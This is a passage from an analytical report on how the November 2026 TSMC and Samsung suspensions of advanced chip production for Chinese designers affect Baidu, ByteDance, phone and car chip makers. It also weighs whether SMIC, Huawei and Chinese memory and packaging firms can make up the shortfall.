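Memory bandwidth adds up across chips. If 16 chips each hold a sixteenth of the 70-billion-parameter model and read it at 500 gigabytes per second, their combined bandwidth is 8,000 gigabytes per second. The chips then have to combine their results, typically twice in each of the model's 80 layers. If each exchange takes 20 microseconds, this adds about 3 milliseconds and raises the time to generate a token from about 9 milliseconds to 12. Splitting a model across chips is normal anyway. *DeepStack* notes that the largest models no longer fit on one chip, even with stacked memory.

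The method works for serving a model of this size, and its power use is tolerable. A server with four TPUs had a design power of 861 watts, or 215 per chip. Allowing for faster memory, 16 such chips would need around 4 kilowatts, compared with perhaps 2 for one B200 and its share of the server and cooling. But the 16 chips together would have only a third of the B200's computing power, so they could serve far fewer users at once.

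Training is much harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. The TPU runs at a quarter of its full speed when multiplying two 16-bit numbers. Even if a 28-nanometre chip could do floating-point arithmetic at that reduced rate, matching 200,000 H100s would take 8.6 million such chips. They would need about 1.8 gigawatts, six times as much as Colossus, excluding the power for the network connecting them.

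The efficiency gap between 28-nanometre chips and the newest ones widens every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of newer chips. At that rate, it improves 25-fold in eleven years. A 28-nanometre designer can copy the gains from better circuit design but not those from smaller transistors.

Electricity costs also offset some of the savings from using older chips. Buteau's *Compute Is Not a Commodity* cites an estimate that AI chips made on leading processes are about 33 times as cost-effective as those made on trailing ones, with energy often costing more than production for the older chips. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a Georgetown University research centre, gives a range of tens to thousands of times for older AI chips and general-purpose chips together. That range is too wide for planning,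 but the TPU suggests that a specialised 28-nanometre chip would be near the bottom of it. A government that wanted domestic computing badly enough could pay the extra cost. TSMC's packaging condition does not prevent this, because circuit boards and cables can connect chips in ordinary packages. Huawei already relies on very large clusters to make up for slower processors.

### Stacking memory on older logic

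Engineers can also stack memory directly on the processor using hybrid bonding, which joins a memory die to a logic die through about 110,000 copper contacts per square millimetre. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) cites measurements of 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each bit read, 77 to 83 per cent less than HBM. For the 70-billion-parameter model at 100 tokens per second, reading the parameters would take less than 50 watts, compared with more than 200 watts from HBM. The paper describes proposed designs with logic at 40 and 28 nanometres, the two processes that TSMC still offers.

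These designs would address the memory limit better than anything else a 28-nanometre designer could do. But Grunewald and Phenicie count hybrid bonding as advanced packaging, so TSMC's condition rules it out. TSMC's checks on layouts and packaging companies would also make it hard for a customer to have the bonding done elsewhere.

Wei Shaojun, a vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, wants to do this entirely in China. According to TrendForce, he proposed in late 2025 to bond 14-nanometre logic to 18-nanometre memory and design the hardware and software together so that data moves less. He said the result could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4-nanometre processors, TrendForce reports. 3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives a claimed speed of 120 trillion operations per second. If that is for 16-bit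 numbers, Nvidia's 4-nanometre H200 is eight times as fast. Wei's design could still compete in producing tokens for a few users, where memory bandwidth matters most, but not in training or in processing long prompts.

Wei also spoke of using the technology for a supercomputer with 10²¹ operations per second, according to Geopolitechs. That would take more than 8 million chips at 120 trillion operations per second each. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* calls the design hypothetical and says there is no evidence that it exists. TSMC could not make the 14-nanometre logic without a US licence, even in an ordinary package, because 14 nanometres is within the suspended range. At 28 nanometres, the same area would hold about half as much logic.

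### Chips for inference only

Some inference chips avoid external memory by keeping the model in SRAM, memory made of transistors on the processor's own die. The Groq 3 LPU, part of Nvidia's Rubin platform, has about 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, according to Hashrate Index. This approach needs no HBM, and each die can go in an ordinary package, so TSMC's conditions do not rule it out.

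On-chip memory, or SRAM, takes up much more silicon in the older process. An SRAM cell, which stores one bit, occupies 0.027 square micrometres in the 7-nanometre process of Chang and colleagues, 0.07 in the 16-nanometre process of Wu and colleagues and about 0.127 at 28 nanometres. The cells for 500 megabytes would cover 108 square millimetres at 7 nanometres but 508 at 28, not counting wiring or arithmetic circuits. Even with 500 megabytes on each chip, the 70-billion-parameter model would need 140 chips, while a single H200 can hold two copies of it.

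*Defying Moore* argues more broadly that specialised 12-nanometre chips can outperform the best 7- and 5-nanometre technology on deep-learning tasks. Google's measurements support the general idea. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as the Intel processor and the Nvidia K80 in the same data centres, and the K80 was also a 28-nanometre chip. But a designer gets this gain only once, and Nvidia has since built similar arithmetic units into its own processors, so a specialised chip made on an old process now has to compete with newer-process chips that are also specialised. TSMC has also suspended its 12-nanometre process for these customers.

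### What remains practical

A 28-nanometre chip without high-bandwidth memory can easily run small models. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 1.5 gigabytes, and a chip whose ordinary memory delivers 50 gigabytes per second could produce about 33 tokens per second, faster than most people read. That is enough for a voice assistant in a car or a home appliance. Image recognition for cameras and factory inspection suits these chips even better, because the models reuse each parameter many times and are less limited by memory speed. In data centres, a company could run speech recognition, search ranking and modest translation models on 28-nanometre chips, as Google did.

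Large language models are practical on such a chip only for work that can wait, such as labelling documents overnight in big batches, and only if the operator accepts the electricity bill. They are a poor fit for AI agents, which may write thousands of tokens before finishing a task. Writing 10,000 tokens takes almost 24 minutes at 7 tokens per second, compared with under a minute and a half at the B200's bandwidth. Nobody with access to newer chips would train a large model on 28-nanometre ones.

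The process is also unsuitable for the main chip of a modern smartphone. A phone's AI models are small, but the same chip runs everything else on the phone, and using five to ten times as much energy per operation would drain the battery.

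## Baidu, ByteDance and the phone makers affected

Neither TSMC nor Samsung has confirmed which products it stopped shipping, according to Faisal. The Financial Times and Nikkei Asia named the customers. The table combines their reports with what is known about each company's chips.

| Designer | Chip | Foundry and node | Volume | Reported effect in November 2026 | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
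| Baidu | Kunlun AI processors | Samsung; current node unknown | About 69,000 in 2024, all models | Samsung stopped some chips | Chinese factories |
| ByteDance | Its own inference chip | Samsung; node unknown | At least 100,000 reportedly planned for 2026 | Samsung stopped some chips | Chinese processors, chips rented abroad |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu AI processors | Reportedly a Chinese factory; name and node unknown | Unknown | None | Not needed if the report is right |
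| MetaX, Enflame | AI processors | Current foundry unknown | Unknown | None | Chinese factories |
| Xiaomi | XRING phone processors | TSMC; 3 nm for the first | Unknown | Affected, extent unknown | Qualcomm and MediaTek |
| Oppo, Vivo | Mostly Qualcomm and MediaTek processors | Mostly TSMC | Unknown | Possible delays | Qualcomm and MediaTek |
| Nio | Self-driving chip | Samsung, 5 nm | Unknown | None | Nvidia's car chips |

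### Baidu's Kunlun processors

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, has moved its chip orders between foundries before. Samsung made the first Kunlun processor at 14 nanometres and packaged it with high-bandwidth memory. Baidu rated it at 260 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,080. The second generation followed in 2021 and, according to Bernstein Research, was made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process. Baidu said in April 2025 that it had connected 30,000 of its third-generation P800 processors in one cluster. It later announced the M100, an inference chip planned for 2026, and the M300, a chip for both training and inference planned for 2027.

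The Financial Times named Kunlun as a Samsung customer, but 박's summary of the article gives no model or process node, so it is unclear whether Samsung was making the P800, the M100 or something older. Faisal, citing Seoul Economic Daily, says Samsung halted shipments to Kunlun and ByteDance, while 박 says the suspension does not cover every chip the two companies buy. 박's version is safer to rely on because it follows the Financial Times more closely and a complete halt would be a much stronger claim.

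If Samsung had been shipping Kunlun processors without a licence, each had to contain fewer than 30 billion transistors and stay within the performance limits. That probably rules out chips designed to compete with Nvidia's in training. The suspension would then have deprived Baidu of inference chips, which it needs in large numbers to run its search and chatbot services. The research firm IDC put Kunlun shipments in 2024 at about 69,000 cards, but there is no public figure for how many came from Samsung.

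Baidu can try to move production of its processors to a Chinese factory. It would have to redesign them for that factory and then compete with Huawei and others for production capacity.

### ByteDance's own chip

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had also started with TSMC. *Further Chip Restrictions on China*, an article on the 2024 halt, says the two companies were working together on AI chips to rival Nvidia's. In February 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance was in talks for Samsung to make an inference chip. Reuters' sources said ByteDance wanted at least 100,000 chips that year and might eventually increase production to 350,000. ByteDance called the information about its chip project inaccurate but did not say what was wrong. The Financial Times describes ByteDance as a Samsung customer, which suggests that the talks led to at least some orders.

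The chip's performance is not public, but the US limits allow a rough estimate. A data-centre chip of this size generally had to stay under 1,600 TPP to avoid a licence. If each chip was just under that limit, 100,000 of them would provide as much computing power as about 10,000 H200s, roughly the number that several large Chinese internet companies had each reportedly obtained. At 350,000 chips, the total would equal about 35,000 H200s. This would be a useful addition for a company that answers enormous numbers of user requests, but not enough to replace Nvidia.

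News of Samsung's suspension came at a bad time for ByteDance, two days after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and on the day the new limit on renting chips abroad took effect.

### Why Samsung's suspension matters

Samsung was the obvious second choice for a Chinese designer that could not use TSMC. After TSMC's 2024 halt, DIGITIMES reported that Chinese customers would probably turn to Samsung and SMIC. All About Industries reported that Samsung had good reason to take them, because it was struggling to fill its production lines without large Chinese orders. Both articles warned that US restrictions could stop Samsung from helping.

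From January 2025, Samsung could lawfully serve these customers by relying on the transistor count. It also made high-bandwidth memory and did its own packaging, so a Chinese company could get most of an AI processor from Samsung alone, as Baidu had done with its first Kunlun. The November 2026 rule ended this at Samsung and TSMC on the same day, so switching between them no longer helps.

Samsung needs Chinese orders less than it did in 2024. Beijing Bulletin's *Samsung foundry rebound gathers pace on AI chip wins*, a June 2026 article based on a Korea Herald report, says that Samsung's advanced production lines were running at full capacity. Samsung was making chips for Nvidia and had signed an eight-year contract with Tesla worth about $16.5 billion. The foundry business had still lost money for five quarters in a row, so it needed sales. But if BIS takes months to decide on a licence,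 Samsung can give the production slots to other customers, and Baidu or ByteDance may have to wait for capacity even after an approval.

Samsung has not given up on these customers and is applying for US licences, according to Popa (2026) in *Samsung leadership shake-up names new memory and mobile chiefs*.

### Alibaba and the independent designers

Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, used TSMC's 12-nanometre process for its first AI processor, the Hanguang 800 of 2019. The chip has 17 billion transistors on 709 square millimetres, and Alibaba's engineers gave its peak speed as 825 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is a TPP of 6,600, well above the 3A090.a threshold of 4,800. The Hanguang could therefore have passed the transistor-count test easily and still have been a controlled AI chip. It reached this speed by specialising in the simple arithmetic of inference, so its TPP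 is a poor measure of its ability to train models. But the weakness in the transistor-count test was more than theoretical, because a Chinese company had designed such a chip years before BIS adopted the test.

It is less certain who makes Alibaba's current processors. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a Chinese company was manufacturing a new Alibaba inference chip in place of TSMC. Alibaba presented its Zhenwu 810E processor in January 2026 but is not known to have said who manufactures it. Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026) reports that Alibaba is expanding its use of its own chips but does not name a foundry either. If the Journal was right and Alibaba has not gone back to a foundry abroad, the suspensions hardly affect its current supply. Tencent also used TSMC in the past, but its current foundry is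 unknown.

The Straits Times expects the restrictions to hit independent AI chip designers as well as the internet groups. This is doubtful for some of the best-known designers, which had already lost access to TSMC. The US put Cambricon on the Entity List in December 2022, followed by Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023. It applied the foreign direct product rule to all three, so TSMC could not make their AI chips without a licence, even while other companies could qualify by transistor count.

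MetaX and Enflame are more likely to have been among the designers who still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November. Reuters reported in 2024 that both had submitted less powerful designs to TSMC in late 2023 to comply with US controls, and they could have done the same under the January 2025 rule. But Reuters' source did not name the designers who still had access, and there is no public evidence that either company was one of them.

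Several of these companies have sold shares to the public since late 2025, including Moore Threads and MetaX in Shanghai and Biren in Hong Kong. In their listing documents, companies in this business commonly hide suppliers' names behind labels such as "Supplier A", partly because naming a foundry could attract the attention of US officials. Investors can therefore see that a designer depends heavily on a few suppliers, but not whether the November rule affects them.

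### Phone chips

Xiaomi is the clearest case among the phone makers because it designs its own main processor. The XRING O1, introduced in May 2025, has 19 billion transistors on 109 square millimetres, and TSMC makes it at 3 nanometres. Xiaomi rates the chip's AI unit at 44 trillion operations per second. If that figure is for 8-bit numbers, as is usual for phones, the TPP is 352, about 7 per cent of the 3A090.a threshold.

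The Financial Times described the change for such chips as the end of an exemption for products not meant for AI. Previously, the O1 could exceed the transistor threshold and still stay outside the controlled category because it had low performance and was used in phones. Xiaomi can no longer use either fact to avoid a licence, even though phone processors are unsuited to data centres.

すまほん!!'s *中国メーカー独自SoC「玄戒O3」に危機？* (2026), an article on a Japanese phone site, says the restrictions could threaten a later Xiaomi processor, the XRING O3. According to Faisal, people briefed on the matter told Nikkei Asia that Xiaomi was among the affected TSMC customers, but Xiaomi did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The size of its order is unknown. A wafer holds about 585 dies the size of the XRING O1, so a million chips would take around 2,100 wafers if four-fifths of the dies worked.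 That would be a small order for TSMC, about 4 per cent of the number of wafers Huawei is thought to have obtained through Sophgo.

Xiaomi can keep selling phones without its own processor. Most of its phones already use chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek. Both are approved designers, so TSMC can still make their processors at the same node and with at least as much computing power as Xiaomi's suspended chip. The restriction therefore hardly reduces the computing power of Chinese phones, though Xiaomi would lose the money it had spent on the design and some of its independence from suppliers.

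Oppo and Vivo are much less exposed than the press reports suggest. Faisal and すまほん!! both relay the claim that TSMC makes phone chips for them, which is true in the sense that TSMC makes most of the Qualcomm and MediaTek processors in their phones. Oppo closed Zeku, its own chip-design company, in 2023. Vivo designs additional photo-processing chips, and TSMC would need a licence to ship any made at 16 nanometres or below. But a phone maker can leave out such a chip, or do its work on the main processor, more easily than it can replace the main processor.

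Unisoc, which these reports do not mention, may account for the largest number of affected phones. The Shanghai company designs processors for cheap phones, and TSMC makes some of these chips at 12 and 6 nanometres. Unisoc supplies roughly a tenth of the world's smartphone processors, or more than 100 million a year. Some use older processes, so the number affected is smaller, but it could still be far above Xiaomi's. Phone makers could switch to MediaTek, but they would have to redesign the circuit board and retest the phone, which is expensive for a product with a thin profit margin.

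### Why a licence may come too late

The industry source whom 박 quotes expects BIS to license phone chips, but the wait for a licence could still disrupt production. If TSMC stopped an order before starting the wafers and applied for a licence on 19 November, a decision could take until 17 February. Manufacturing would then take until the middle of May, and packaging, testing and phone assembly probably until late June. A phone planned for the spring would miss its launch date even if BIS approved all its chips. According to すまほん!!, only chips that were already in transit on 19 November and arrive by 21 December avoid the wait.

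Designers of other consumer electronics face the same problem with much less powerful chips. Morales includes televisions among the threatened products. An extreme example is the RK3588 from the Chinese designer Rockchip, an 8-nanometre processor for tablets, display screens and small computers. It can do 6 trillion AI operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 48, or 1 per cent of the 3A090.a threshold. A foundry abroad would still need a licence to ship it. TV makers can buy from MediaTek or Realtek, both approved Taiwanese designers, but a company that has built its software around a Rockchip processor would need time to switch.

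### Car chips

Many Chinese designers of car chips are also affected, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. The suspension includes 16- and 14-nanometre processes, which manufacturers still use widely for vehicles and consumer products, as InternetUA notes. Horizon Robotics' Journey 5 and Black Sesame's A1000, two Chinese processors for driver assistance, both use TSMC's 16-nanometre process. The 2024 halt apparently spared car chips, but the November rule makes no exception for them.

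Carmakers cannot replace a chip as quickly as phone makers can. The main driving processor must withstand years of heat, cold and vibration, and the manufacturer has to retest its safety software on any replacement. A carmaker without a stockpile would have to delay some cars or sell them with fewer driver-assistance features. If BIS treats car chips like phone chips, most licence applications should eventually succeed. But the most powerful car chips are harder to distinguish from data-centre processors, because both are designed to run large neural networks.

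The electric-car maker Nio uses a self-driving chip made on Samsung's 5-nanometre process, according to Beijing Bulletin. Nio has said that the chip contains more than 50 billion transistors, which was too many to qualify under the transistor count. If Samsung was still lawfully shipping the chip to Nio in 2026, it must have had a licence, which the November rule did not cancel. Nio may therefore be less affected than a company with a much smaller chip that had relied on the count.

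In June, BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, was in talks with Samsung about 4- and 2-nanometre chips. Neither company is known to have announced an order. Any chips BYD designed itself would now need a licence, so Samsung would have to decide whether to reserve scarce capacity for a customer it might not be allowed to serve. BYD could still buy driving processors from Nvidia or Qualcomm.

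### Designers outside China

Neither Faisal nor InternetUA names the designers outside China whose shipments TSMC held for review. They could include companies in Singapore or Malaysia, which also can no longer rely on the transistor count, and European or Taiwanese companies with Chinese investors.

For a small company, even a temporary stop can be serious. A start-up often has only one product and one foundry, and it may have to show investors working chips before it can raise more money. Large customers can usually sell another product in the meantime.

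### How large the suspension is

The press reports give no figure for the suspended volume, but TSMC's part of it cannot exceed the company's total sales to China. Those sales were 11 per cent of its 2024 revenue of about $90 billion, or roughly $10 billion. At that rate, sales for the six weeks from 19 November to the end of the year would be a little over $1.1 billion. The suspended amount must be lower, because this total includes chips made on older processes. Samsung does not publish an equivalent figure for its foundry.

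Most of the suspended chips are probably for ordinary products. Unisoc sells more phone processors in a week than the 100,000 AI chips that ByteDance reportedly wanted in a year, though an AI processor uses much more silicon. Chinese makers of bitcoin-mining machines, such as Bitmain, also buy large numbers of advanced chips, which the rule does not exempt either. The revenue that TSMC and Samsung lose will therefore be a poor measure of how much AI computing China loses.

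Counting chips may also understate the damage to Baidu and ByteDance. Chinese technology companies were already short of components because of record memory prices and limited capacity at SMIC, according to Now Finance, a Hong Kong site relaying the Financial Times. If Chinese foundries had spare capacity, the companies could have switched suppliers at extra cost, but without it they may need months to place even a modest order that Samsung cancels.

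## Whether SMIC, Huawei and Chinese memory makers can replace TSMC

SMIC, China's largest foundry, was using 97.3 per cent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, before TSMC and Samsung suspended any orders. The figure appears in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article about who could take the returning orders, published in the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper. It covers every process SMIC runs, most of them old, so it is a poor guide to how many AI processors China can make. An AI processor needs advanced wafers, memory and packaging, and the factories that supply these need machines. The scarcest of these limits output. For Huawei in 2026, that was high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while smaller designers also struggled to get wafers.

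### Printing fine lines without extreme-ultraviolet light

TSMC prints the densest layers of its newest chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to ship one to China. SMIC uses older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. In one exposure, these machines can print parallel lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. A 7-nanometre-class chip needs lines 40 nanometres apart or less.

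SMIC closes this gap by repeated patterning. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges, and other machines coat them with a thin film, etch the film off everything except the sides of the ridges, and then remove the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin walls, which doubles the number of lines and halves their spacing. Repeating the steps with the walls as the new ridges halves the spacing again.

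For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor to study SMIC's newest process, N+3. They infer that SMIC printed the pattern for the transistor fins at a spacing of 128 nanometres and halved it twice, to 32. The lowest layer of wiring, spaced at 32.5 nanometres, also seems to need two halvings, and the next two layers need one.

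N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. It is slightly denser than TSMC's N6 (107.7 million), an improved 7-nanometre process that uses EUV and is several generations old.

SMIC has to process each wafer more to reach this density. Each halving of the line spacing adds rounds of coating and etching, and SMIC needs further exposures to cut the lines to length. The extra steps take machine time, so a factory with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers a month. Each one can also leave a flaw or put one pattern slightly out of line with another. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 does not match N6 in cost or maturity. They estimate that a future N+4 could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, but SMIC would probably have to halve the spacing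 twice on more layers.

### How many advanced wafers China makes

SMIC no longer reports revenue from its most advanced processes separately, as DIGITIMES's *US directive halts TSMC's sub-7nm supply to China* (2024) pointed out, so outsiders have to estimate its capacity. In 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these figures conservative.

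Nikkei's sources gave a much lower estimate in February 2026, saying China was producing fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). The two estimates may count different things, since a factory can have machines installed that are not yet producing saleable chips. But that would hardly explain the whole difference, and neither estimate comes with data that others can check.

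Nikkei's sources also said China aims to reach 100,000 wafers within one to two years, and some mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. The first target looks optimistic given SMIC's published figures. Its total monthly capacity, reported in 200-millimetre equivalents, grew from 1.097 million wafers in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.117 million in the third. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area, so the increase equals almost 9,000 of the larger wafers. According to AnySilicon, SMIC had added about 8,000 in the second quarter. Going from 20,000 advanced wafers to 100,000 in two years would mean adding 10,000 every quarter, more than SMIC has recently added across all its processes.

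But SMIC can convert older production lines, and other companies are expanding too. In August 2025, TrendForce relayed a Financial Times report that a factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year, with two more to follow. According to the same report, SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026. Huawei has not published output figures for any of these factories.

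Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has also begun 7-nanometre production. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* projected output of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Ahmad and Wagner say SMIC is licensing N+3 and the process before it to Hua Hong because the government told it to. This makes Chinese production less dependent on one company, but a newcomer usually has worse yields at first, even with a licensed process.

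### Yield on large dies

A single flaw can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If the flaws are evenly scattered, the share of working dies falls exponentially with area. In a study of Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Kirin phone processor. If 70 per cent of these worked, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would work.

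The 70 per cent is an assumption, and SMIC does not publish its yields. Someone close to China's AI chip makers told the Economic Observer that yields on small chips were nearly ideal but that yields on large AI dies would take time to improve.

Huawei has adapted its processors to this problem. The Ascend 910C contains two computing dies of about 665 square millimetres, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At Epoch AI's illustrative rate of flaws, one wafer would provide:

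910C: 80 dies × 18% ≈ 14 working dies, enough for 7 processors

950: 143 dies × 35% ≈ 50 working dies, enough for 25 processors

The 950 is weaker than the 910C, with a TPP of 8,000 compared with 12,480. But a wafer of its smaller dies still provides more than twice as much total computing power. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* discusses combining smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese designers to get reasonable yields and large volumes. Designers can also switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell it as a slower model, so this calculation understates the usable yield.

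### High-bandwidth memory

Each HBM stack contains eight or more thinned dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and one bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, was producing very little HBM at the beginning of 2026. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Since a memory wafer takes about five months to end up in a finished processor, much of the growth in 2026 won't increase processor output until 2027.

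Huawei has been relying on foreign memory in the meantime. Chinese companies bought roughly 13 million HBM stacks of 16 gigabytes each before US controls took effect in December 2024. If 80 per cent went to Huawei, as Epoch AI assumes, it had about 166 million gigabytes. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used around 122 million, including losses in packaging. The remaining 45 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei apparently also used smuggled memory in 2025 and so drew less from the stockpile, which raises the estimate for 2026 to 430,000.

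Epoch AI's estimate for all of Huawei's 2026 production comes to 1.5 million processors, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's own expectations:

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 128 GB, probably not HBM | Probably CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 128 GB of HBM | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 |
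| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 96 GB of HBM | CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 96 GB of HBM | Smuggling in 2026 |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. It derived them from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. The stockpile estimate is firmer, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will have to depend on Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM, and processors that don't use HBM.

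The 950PR belongs to the last group. It reads its memory at 1,600 gigabytes per second, compared with 4,000 for the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the processing of prompts, which depends less on memory speed than generating answers does. An operator can run prefill on 950PRs and generate the answers on 950DTs, so the scarce HBM goes where it is most useful.

Buying more HBM abroad is not a realistic alternative. Lin Meibing, chief analyst at the chip-industry outlet ICTIME, told the Economic Observer that Nvidia and foreign cloud companies have booked almost all the 2027 output of HBM3E, a recent generation, and that supplies of the previous generation will shrink noticeably. Lin also said that HBM is a more serious bottleneck for Chinese AI chips than advanced wafers.

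### Packaging

Packaging is a smaller obstacle. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work to China for decades, and JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have grown into large packaging and test companies (OSATs). JCET raised its investment plan for 2026 from 11 billion to 18.2 billion yuan (roughly $2.5 billion), mainly to expand advanced packaging, according to the Economic Observer. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) describes smaller specialist packaging houses and start-ups that are also moving into the field and increasingly aiming at AI chips.

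These investments do not show how many large AI processors the companies can package successfully. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of Huawei's processors survive packaging, which would mean that a fifth of the good dies and memory entering the process are lost. Each failure costs more as packages grow because it wastes more silicon.

Huawei's plans will make packaging harder. Huawei wants the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. SMIC's next process would fit only about 20 per cent more transistors into each square millimetre, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also plans to stack computing dies by 2030, using a method it calls LogicFolding. According to DIGITIMES's *Taiwan, US, and China OSAT strategies diverge* (2026), Huawei's approach could reshape competition among Chinese packaging companies.

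Two computing dies are stacked by joining them through tiny copper contacts, and export controls still let China buy most of the bonding machines needed. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of one type, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter. But stacking makes heat much harder to remove, and an Ascend processor produces hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor.

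### Equipment

Export controls limit Chinese factories most in lithography. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese companies to produce advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so it expects SMIC to remain at 5- to 7-nanometre-class processes for the rest of the decade. In memory, the controls cover the machines that fill the vertical connections in a stack with metal and the American machines that etch the holes for those connections, but not equivalent Japanese etching machines.

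Chinese factories also have trouble getting machines that they are allowed to buy. Foundries everywhere are expanding at once, and SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said on 13 November that popular machines take 16 to 24 months to arrive. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Che and Baptista, 2026) reports that some take longer. Late deliveries held SMIC's capital spending in the third quarter to $1.09 billion. If SMIC ordered more machines in December 2026 in response to the November rule, most would arrive between April and December 2028, and its engineers would then have to install and adjust them.

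Chinese toolmakers could shorten the wait for some manufacturing steps. Lin (2026), an analyst at Bernstein, found that they were still taking market share from foreign rivals and expected their share at DRAM factories to rise sharply in 2027 as those factories switch away from US suppliers. This would help CXMT in particular. But a factory needs a suitable machine for every step, so a good Chinese etching machine does not make up for a missing lithography machine.

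### From wafers to processors

These estimates allow a rough calculation of how many processors China's wafers could provide in a year. The low case uses Nikkei's upper limit for early 2026, and the high case uses SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. Both use the Ascend 950 and assume that half of all advanced wafers go to AI processors and the rest to phone chips and other products.

| Step | Low case | High case |
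|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers per month | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Half of these for AI processors, per year | 120,000 | 360,000 |
| Dies of 400 mm² per wafer | 143 | 143 |
| Share of dies that work | 20% | 50% |
| Working dies per year | 3.4 million | 25.7 million |
| Processors, at two dies each | 1.7 million | 12.9 million |
| Processors left if 80% survive packaging | 1.4 million | 10.3 million |
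| Equivalent number of H200s, by TPP | 0.7 million | 5.2 million |

The yields of 20 and 50 per cent on these dies are also assumptions, and Epoch AI's example uses 35 per cent. Yields of 20 and 50 per cent correspond to about 58 and 79 per cent on a phone processor. The high case also assumes that factories run at the full 60,000 wafers all year, which is generous for capacity that SMIC was still adding.

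According to Epoch AI, Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s or H200s. The low case is 3 per cent of this and the high case is 23 per cent.

But this calculation assumes there is enough memory, which there is not. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM assumes that they use 75 per cent of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, which it puts at a tenth of CXMT's. If other designers used the remaining HBM in similar processors, the whole country could make about 310,000. Together these would have about 0.7 per cent of Nvidia's computing power, and their dies would need only about 1,300 wafers a month at a yield of 35 per cent. Even in the low case, China makes many more wafers than it needs for the processors it can equip with its own HBM.

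Huawei's actual output is higher than this because of the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. Its 1.5 million processors in 2026 have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Some of the 910Cs among them may still contain dies that TSMC made for Sophgo.

### Huawei's large clusters

Huawei tries to make up for weaker processors by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks so they can exchange data almost as though they were one machine. By TPP, it has almost twice the computing power of a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s, but it uses over five times as many processors. Huawei plans to ship the Atlas 950 SuperPoD at the end of 2026. It connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, which together have the computing power of about 4,100 H200s.

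A cluster of this size cannot give every processor a full-speed connection to every other. In a rack of 72, Nvidia's switches can carry everything the processors send at once. Huawei's larger system arranges its connections in levels, from racks to groups of racks to the whole cluster, and data travelling between distant processors has to share the connections in between. Programmers therefore have to keep most communication between nearby processors. Huawei does not publish figures for data flow between distant parts of the cluster, so outsiders cannot judge how well this works.

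Large clusters also don't increase the supply of processors. The 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM would fill only 29 SuperPoDs of 8,192 processors each.

### Who gets the capacity

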